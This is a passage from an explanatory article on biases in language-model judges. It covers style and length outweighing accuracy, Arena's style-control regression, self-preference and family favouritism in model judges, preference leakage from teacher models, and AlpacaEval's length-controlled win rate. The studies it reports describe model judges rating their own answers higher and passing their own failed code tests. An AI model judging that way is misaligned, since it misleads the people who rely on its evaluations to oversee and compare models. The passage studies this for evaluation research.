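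The abstract reports that judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were short or ungrammatical. This is true only of some judges and some errors, and the comparison with short answers is debatable because the minor errors were often trivial. A reader might reasonably accept an invented name in exchange for twice as much advice. The model judges' instructions also listed level of detail as a criterion.

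Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers at 1158, the ungrammatical ones at 1018 and those with major errors at 794. GPT-4 could therefore detect many of the errors, but had given them less weight than presentation in its overall verdict. Separate ratings didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955.

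### What judged scores track

Later work with newer judges also found that style could count for more than accuracy, but the size of the effect is harder to establish. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared judged scores with scores on tests that have known answers, and examined how judges combine several criteria into one verdict.

SOS-Bench, which scores models against known answers, combines 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions in total. Of these, 22,550 test world knowledge, which includes mathematics, reasoning and coding, and only 740 test instruction following. The remaining 129,090 cover safety, including social bias, toxic language and attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help.

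Feuer and colleagues then compared models before and after preference training, which uses pairs of answers where one is marked as better than the other. The judged score is from Arena-Hard, and each cell gives the scores before and after this training.

| Original training data | Judged score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
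| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score rose by at least half each time, while the knowledge score fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer. A large gain on Arena-Hard is therefore poor evidence that a model knows more. But preference training may have made the answers clearer or more useful in ways that SOS-Bench doesn't test, so the gain isn't necessarily an error.

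In a comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. The paper's abstract states that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is stronger than these numbers support. With only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9.

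### How judges weigh style against accuracy

To see what drives a judge's overall verdict, Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall preference. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores, averaged over the four judges.

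| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style far more weight than the other criteria, but they base this on correlations, which don't measure weight. A judge that liked an answer for its content might also have given it a high mark for style, which would produce the same numbers. The correlation for correctness was 0.881, which doesn't suggest that the judges ignored it. The instructions also defined "style" unusually, as varied, creative and friendly writing, and discouraged long lists. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of headings or bold text.

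More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which one model's answers were altered and GPT-4o mini judged them again. The model's score fell by 13% when one important fact in each answer was changed, by 8% when the vocabulary was made repetitive, by 63% when the answers were compressed, and by 96% when they were rewritten in a sarcastic tone. For a model with a 50% win rate, those losses would leave 43.5%, 46%, 18.5% and 2%.

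The changes differed greatly in size. The sarcastic rewrite affected nearly every sentence, whereas the factual change might affect one line of a long answer. In the paper's example, the only change to a guide to building a chatbot was advice not to normalize some data. The compressed answers may also have lost useful content, since the rewriting prompt called for removing "helpful tips". The modified instructions also barred the judge from first writing its own answer, a step in the normal Arena-Hard procedure that might have exposed some of the errors.

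The test still shows that a model can make one important mistake in every answer and lose little of its score. It doesn't show how much a judge would deduct if the errors were as pervasive as the sarcasm.

### How Arena controls for style

Arena can't plant flaws in its models' answers, but it has enough votes to estimate how style and winning go together. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. It adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression:

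1. For each vote, count the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text in both answers.
2. For each feature, compute (A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count), and rescale the results so that the four features are comparable.
3. Add these four numbers to the row for that vote, beside the entries that identify the two models.
4. Fit the strengths of all the models and the effects of the four features together.
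5. Rank the models by their strengths alone.

The second step makes the differences proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

With the coefficients that LMSYS reported, the fitted formula is

log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

where a and b are the models' strengths and the other terms are the rescaled differences. If two answers have the same length and formatting, those terms are zero and only a − b remains. The style-controlled strengths therefore estimate how often each model would win if its answers matched its opponent's on all four features.

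Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and A's answers are always one unit longer than B's but have the same formatting. The log odds of a 60% win rate are 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, which leaves 0.156 for the difference in strength. If their answers were equally long, A would win about 54% of the votes.

The estimate of the length effect comes largely from votes between the same two models, A and B. The difference in length varies by prompt, and the regression measures whether A wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. As in the study by Ansari and colleagues, this does not separate the effect of length from that of content, since A may write more when it has more to contribute.

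LMSYS also fitted the formula with only some of the features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Leaving length out of Arena's analysis more than triples the coefficient for lists, which means that much of the apparent preference for formatting was a preference for longer answers. But most of the model judges in Soumik's tests responded at least as strongly to formatting as to length. The two results are not directly comparable, because Soumik kept the content fixed, while Arena's length coefficient includes the effect of any content the extra words added.

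### Which models rose and fell

Style control changed the middle of the leaderboard much more than the top. ChatGPT-4o stayed first overall, while some smaller models fell sharply. The table shows some of the largest changes and also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them.

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
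|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from joint 2nd to joint 1st. GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

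LMSYS had begun by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. The new rankings fit that experience better, but this isn't an independent check, because the same users' impressions had prompted the correction. LMSYS also didn't compare the rankings with any measure of correctness.

### Emoji and tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added each answer's emoji count and tone to the same regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, with instructions to ignore how positive or negative the subject was.

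| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

Voters liked enthusiasm, but emoji made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. These changes reflect length, formatting and tone together, so they don't show how much tone contributed.

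Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last result occurs because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer one that does it with conviction. In those cases, a harsh tone is part of following the instruction.

### When style control became the default

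Arena's main text leaderboard now applies style control by default. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the "default view".

LMArena had made style control the default by August 2025. In May, it still presented style control as a feature that showed how preferences change when style is filtered out. On August 26, it announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards already used the correction. The changelog begins in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened before then.

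Arena has since used the same method for influences unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began including votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. It found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and that models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage, so it added a term for each effect.

### Whether presentation is part of quality

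The main argument against removing style is that users care about it. LMSYS wrote when it introduced the correction that human preference depends on "not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena has also described tone, formatting and emotional resonance as components of preference. If the leaderboard is meant to measure which answers people prefer, a preference for well-presented answers is part of the result. The style-controlled ranking instead measures what people would prefer if all models wrote equally long answers with the same formatting.

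Users may never encounter that hypothetical situation. A person choosing a chatbot gets its style along with its knowledge, and may be better served by a slightly less capable model that explains things clearly. The correction can also remove credit for knowledge. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to measure the effect of length with randomized trials.

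The opposing argument is that a vote records only what a person preferred at the time. A user who later learns that the winning answer was wrong might want to take the vote back. This suggests judging each style feature by whether readers would still value it after learning which claims were true. They would usually still value a clear layout, but not confident wording around a false claim.

### A clear layout that helps the reader

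If a user asks how to cool and store a large pot of rice safely, one answer might give five steps in a numbered list and another might give the same steps in a dense paragraph. A cook is less likely to skip a step when following the list. This is a real advantage, so a judge who recognizes it and prefers the list is not showing a bias.

Style control removes only the average effect of lists, so a model that uses them only where they help keeps most of the credit for doing so. Suppose using a list adds 0.20 to the log odds of winning on half of all prompts, such as requests for instructions, and subtracts 0.14 on the other half, such as requests for comfort. The average effect is +0.03, close to Arena's estimate. Against an opponent that never uses lists, a model that always uses them gains 0.03 on average, and style control removes all of it. A model that uses lists only where they help gains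 0.10 on average, and style control removes only 0.015 of it.

The result is less fair to a model whose users mostly ask for instructions, since lists would help nearly all of its answers. By treating search separately, Arena acknowledges that one set of coefficients may not suit every kind of task.

Formatting may matter more when two models are closely matched. Liu (2026) analyzed about 98,000 Arena votes using eleven features of the text, including word count, bullet points and a score for flattery. A regression on these features alone ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time. This fell to 58.5% when the models' overall win rates were within five percentage points. In these close contests, the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Flattery had no detectable effect.

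Liu's result of 58.5% is only 8.5 points above chance and leaves most of the outcome unexplained, so it doesn't support the conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Two models with the same overall win rate can also give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may be the better organized one. Liu's comparison therefore can't distinguish voters who reward neat paragraphs from those who reward the clear thinking behind them.

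### Confident wording around a false claim

Suppose two answers about the leftover rice both contain the false claim about reheating. One says that thorough reheating "will definitely destroy" the toxin. The other says that reheating probably destroys it, but that the user should check. The confident answer is worse because the reader is more likely to act on it. A judge who prefers it for sounding authoritative is wrong under almost any definition of quality.

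A model's confidence can still help readers decide what to check, if it sounds certain only when it is very likely to be right. A judge should then reward answers whose confidence matches their accuracy, which requires knowing whether their claims are true.

Many model judges do poorly at a similar task. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 600 research ideas from conference papers in different styles. Some rewrites also removed the idea's supporting substance or introduced faulty reasoning, then presented the result with great confidence or grand claims. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the sound, plainly worded idea above its damaged and embellished counterpart in only 55% of pairs.

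The judges varied widely. With no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B chose correctly in 94% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%. Ties counted as failures, so a very low figure can mean that a judge gave both ideas the same score, not that it preferred the worse one. The study used open-weight judges, some very small, so its average may not apply to the strongest models.

Persuasive wording may not have been the main cause, because the same judges often missed differences in substance, whatever the style. In another set of pairs, where one version simply had more or sounder substance, they scored that version higher only 50% of the time. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style raised their success on the embellished pairs only from 55% to 57%. A separate model trained to identify the style and tell the judge how to allow for it raised success to 90%, although it may have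 learned to recognize this benchmark's particular rewrites.

Arena's correction can't solve this problem because it has no term for confidence, and adding one would penalize confident wording in true and false answers alike. If voters miss the false claim about reheating, their votes still raise the model's estimated strength, even when both answers have identical length and formatting. Detecting the error requires checking the claim itself, for example against a reference answer or with a judge who assesses accuracy separately.

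## Resemblance to the judge or to a reference model

An answer can also score higher because it resembles a particular model's writing. That model may be the judge, or it may be a reference model that supplies the benchmark's standard. There are four possibilities:

| What the answer resembles | Why its score may rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own writing | The judge favors familiar text or shares the answer's mistakes | Measured in many experiments |
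| The fixed opponent's answer | The judge can hardly tell the two apart, which moves the win rate toward 50% | Follows from how a win rate works |
| A model-written reference answer | The reference has the same errors and the same choice of content | Inferred from experiments on shared errors |
| The writing of the rubric's author | The rubric lists what that model would have said | Suspected |

Most of the research concerns resemblance to the judge. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other judges rate them. It often extends to the judge's family, meaning other models from the same developer.

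### Favoritism or better answers

The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a judge's own answers may be better than the others, in which case it is right to rank them first.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to control for answer quality by comparing the verdicts of eight model judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, and three judges had slightly negative gaps.

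Part of GPT-4's gap may arise because people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs. When they preferred the other model's answer, that answer was probably only slightly better or the vote was partly luck, so even an impartial judge would have agreed with them less often.

A safer method keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to 194 prompts. No judge rated its own answers, but judges did rate those of other models in their family. The difference between how often a judge picked its own family's answers and how often it picked other families' answers mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge favored Qwen by 16.0 points and the Yi judge appeared unbiased, at −0.4, but Qwen's answers were the strongest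 and Yi's the weakest.

The corrected measure is

family lift = win rate from the family's own judge − average win rate from the other judges

Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% when the other three models judged. Yi's won 49.7% when Yi was the judge and 42.1% with the others. Both win rates were 7.6 points higher when the model judged its own answers. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across the four models was 6.7.

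These judges also changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers switched places. Awuni and colleagues counted such pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them, so the lifts may be too low.

### Eight models judging their own medical answers

Ansari and colleagues also kept the answers fixed in their study of 620 medical questions, but they used newer models and had each judge rank all the answers at once. The eight models that wrote the answers, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, also judged them. The judges saw the answers in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them. Each judge rated the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness before ranking them.

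The main measure is

rank advantage = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). If a judge ranks its own answer 3rd and the other judges give it an average rank of 4.2, the advantage is 1.2 places.

The table also shows the score advantage, which is the average rating a judge gave its own answers minus the average rating the other judges gave them. The last column is the share of competing answers that each judge ranked below its own.

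| Model | Average rank, all judges | Rank advantage | Score advantage | Competitors ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
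| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The measures disagree because they make different comparisons. Terra rated its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all competitors' answers, which can happen when a judge gives everyone low ratings. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below competitors' answers, but not as far below as the other judges did.

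The rank advantage is also limited by how highly the other judges rank a model's answers. They placed Opus's answers about 2nd on average, so its advantage couldn't have been much larger than 1. Opus put its own answers first almost every time, so its advantage of +0.97 doesn't show that it was less biased than Sol.

The other judges aren't a neutral standard either. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven answers move down by an average of one seventh of a place. If all eight judges do this, the measured advantage is 8/7 of the real one. The measured average of 1.22 places would then be about 1.07 places relative to an impartial ranking, so most of the effect remains.

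Ansari and colleagues tested whether judges favored their own answers because the criteria happened to describe each judge's own style. They had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, and the average advantage was 1.26 places, about the same as with the criteria. They also tested whether judges favor their own names by labeling each answer with its author on 200 questions. The advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding names is therefore not an effective safeguard, because judges favor their own answers even when the answers are unlabeled.

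Judges also showed self-preference in 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, by 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation they saw. It appeared in every medical specialty and varied much more between judges than between specialties.

The average rank advantage was about as large as the 1.31-place gain associated with doubling an answer's length. A preference for length shared by all judges can't explain the rank advantage, because they all read the same answer. But if a model writes long answers and also favors them more than other judges do, its preference for length will show up as self-preference. The study's evidence on this is mixed. Doubling the length was associated with 0.54 places less self-preference on single questions, but with 0.24 to 0.33 places more in conversations.

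A judge may sometimes rank its own answer higher because the answer has a merit that the other judges miss. Keeping the answer fixed across judges can't rule this out, and the physician review that might have done so was unfinished.

### Criteria that a program can check

If a program can check the answers, researchers can count how often a judge wrongly prefers its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined cases in which the judge's own answer was objectively worse. On a set of programming tasks, eleven judges still picked their own answer in 40% to 68% of these cases. But random guessing would give 50%, so these errors alone don't show favoritism. A judge that favors itself would wrongly pick its own answers more often than it wrongly picks other models' answers.

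Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made that comparison for rubrics with yes-or-no criteria. Such criteria might seem to leave little room for taste. For each of twelve judges, they took the criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

self-preference ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers ÷ share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers

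A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient toward everyone also gets a ratio of 1.

One experiment used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 5,685 software tests as the criteria. The judge read a program and decided whether it would pass each test. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

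GPT-5's failures might have been subtler than those of weaker models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed. Against three such models, the ratios were still between 5 and 12, so subtler failures probably don't explain the whole effect. But GPT-5 may have missed its own bugs because it repeated the reasoning that led to them, not because it preferred its own style.

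On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the ratios were statistically significant. Self-preference there was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked answers against criteria.

HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, the small Gemma 4B gave itself 10.9, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. Absence-based criteria strengthened self-preference slightly, raising the odds of an undeserved verdict by about 8% when a judge assessed its own answer.

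Using several judges reduced the problem but didn't solve it. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the vote didn't always correct an error.

### Familiar text and self-recognition

The judges in these studies usually weren't told who had written an answer, so something in the text must have influenced them. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favor text that is easy for them to predict, and used perplexity to measure how predictable it was.

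A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token). Perplexity combines these probabilities into a measure of how surprising a text is to that model. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a judge reads the question about leftover rice. It assigns the words in the answer "Throw it away" probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their product is 0.125, so the perplexity is 2, as if the judge were choosing between two equally likely words each time. It assigns the words in "Bin the lot" probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, for a product of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10. Both answers give the same advice, but a judge that favors low-perplexity text would prefer the first. A model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity when it is the judge.

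Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most of the judges favored the less surprising answer, and four of the six original judges did so more strongly than people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. Whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for four of the six. The researchers concluded that judges favor their own answers because they prefer familiar text. But they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

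Awuni and colleagues found that familiarity explains only part of judges' preference for their own model family. Text from a judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced their estimate of the preference by 61%. They caution that this is not the share caused by familiarity, because something else, such as a judge's idea of a good answer, could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. A direct test would make answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

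Pombal and colleagues compared answers with similar perplexities and still found self-preference on two of three benchmarks. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench. These groups were broad, so a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than others in the same group. Even so, the results don't support the claim that perplexity accounts for all self-preference.

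Another explanation is that judges recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose in proportion to their recognition accuracy.

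The self-recognition account differs from the familiarity account because a judge can prefer predictable text without identifying its author. Panickssery and colleagues didn't test perplexity. They note that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Training a model to recognize its own writing may make it more sensitive to features of style that it already favored.

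Adding model names to the texts had mixed effects. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names. On the other set, swapping had no clear effect. In the newer medical study, showing the true names slightly reduced self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This is evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference, although the two groups of answers may have differed in other ways.

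### Judges that share training data or mistakes

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and the new model can come to resemble it. If the stronger model then acts as judge, it may favor the new model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and tested for it, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B to write the training answers.

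Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a student on each set of answers, starting from the same base model. They then compared two students at a time, with both teachers as judges. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from both teachers, and it is averaged over the two students. If each teacher gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student would average 50% and the score would be 20%.

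| Teachers, also acting as judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The judges read the same answers, so differences in quality between the students can't explain the leakage. But all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favors its own student over the other's, in which case the score wouldn't reflect a preference they share.

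Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models replaced the teachers as judges, and to 2.8% with more distant members of the same families. Leakage was 5.2% when the teachers chose between answers for training instead of writing them.

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. But a small trained classifier identified the teacher 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of it. To find out which traces mattered, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, rewriting the style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and rewriting the format reduced it to 9.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that presentation accounts for some of the leakage, though the rewriting may also have removed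 small differences in content or made all the answers sound like the model that rewrote them.

Judges can also reward a model for sharing their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

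Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, they exceed chance by 16 points out of a possible 32, which gives a similarity of 0.5 in a simplified version of the measure. The full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give it.

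Goel and colleagues measured how similar models were to nine judges on a multiple-choice version of 8,707 difficult questions, then had the judges mark the models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this could reflect ability, because strong models and strong judges are both often right and therefore agree. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

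In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama got 51%. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, since models from different companies can make similar mistakes. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

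A correct answer key should reduce this problem, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own knowledge. Lin's exam-grading study, in which the judges had official answers, found no self-preference, but the study was small and could have missed a weak effect.

### Fixed opponents, reference answers and rubrics

Resembling the fixed opponent can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's, because an impartial judge should pick each of two nearly identical answers about half the time. Suppose a third of a model's answers become almost the same as the opponent's. If the model would normally win 30% of its comparisons, its win rate rises to (2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 50%), or about 37%. If it would normally win 70%, its win rate falls to about 63%.

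When the opponent is also the judge, as in the version of AlpacaEval that uses GPT-4 Turbo for both, self-preference favors the opponent. If it added 7 points to the opponent's win rate, about the average family lift that Awuni and colleagues measured, a model that deserved 50% would get 43%. The ranking wouldn't change if every model lost the same 7 points, but a model that wrote like GPT-4 Turbo might lose fewer points and overtake a better one.

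Li, Sun and colleagues looked for such an effect on real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models and the two benchmarks differ in many ways. It also doesn't separate the effect of resembling the judge from that of resembling the opponent.

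If a model-written reference answer for the rice question said that reheating destroys the toxin, the judge might mark down the correct short answer and reward the long one for its error. Models related to the one that wrote the reference would be more likely to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues' results make this plausible, but in their experiment the judge relied on its own knowledge rather than a written reference.

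A reference answer can favor models related to the one that wrote it, even when everything in it is true. It might mention food poisoning symptoms and leave out refrigeration, although both are useful. A rubric written by a model could do the same, because a model asked what a good answer should contain may list what it would have said. Related models would then meet more of the criteria. The HealthBench results can't show whether this happens, because physicians wrote that rubric and the self-preference came from how the judges applied it.

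A high score against a model-written standard may therefore reflect resemblance or quality. Two models may both say to throw the rice away because they had the same training, or because it is the right advice. As with favoritism in judges, researchers could try to separate the two by keeping the answers and the judge fixed while several models and a human expert each write a reference answer or a rubric. Good advice should score well under most of these standards. If a model's answers score higher only when a related model wrote the standard, the extra points probably come from resemblance, though an expert would still need to check whether the related model had included something correct that the others missed.

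## Adjusting scores for length

When longer answers score higher, a benchmark's developers can estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtract it. AlpacaEval and HealthBench both do this, with different formulas. Whether the adjusted scores are better than the raw ones depends on how well the estimate fits the models being compared and how much of the subtracted credit was for padding.

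### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the fixed opponent's. Their method starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

log odds of a win = (θₘ − θᵦ) + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψᵦ) × γ

The three terms represent the model, the length difference and the prompt:

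- θₘ and θᵦ are the general strengths of the tested model and the opponent.
- d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the opponent, and ψₘ and ψᵦ measure how much each model's results depend on that difficulty.

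The tanh function is nearly linear for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. The prompt term accounts for an opponent being weaker at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. This term explains some of the variation in the results, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it isn't a correction.

After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of a win on each prompt from the other two terms, and average the results. Suppose a model's answer to the leftover rice question is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and φ is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. If the model term is −0.50 and the prompt term is +0.10, the log odds are 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log odds are −0.40, and the chance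 falls to 40%.

The adjusted win rate keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate, so a model compared with itself still scores 50%. Most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose this symmetry.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the prompts once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the scores of the others. Each model also has its own length coefficient, φ, whereas Arena's style control uses one for all models. Like style control, the method can't separate the effect of length from that of useful content.

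### Results from 2024

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with their ordinary answers. The table shows the win rates, in percent, of four of these models, all from 2023, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
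| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

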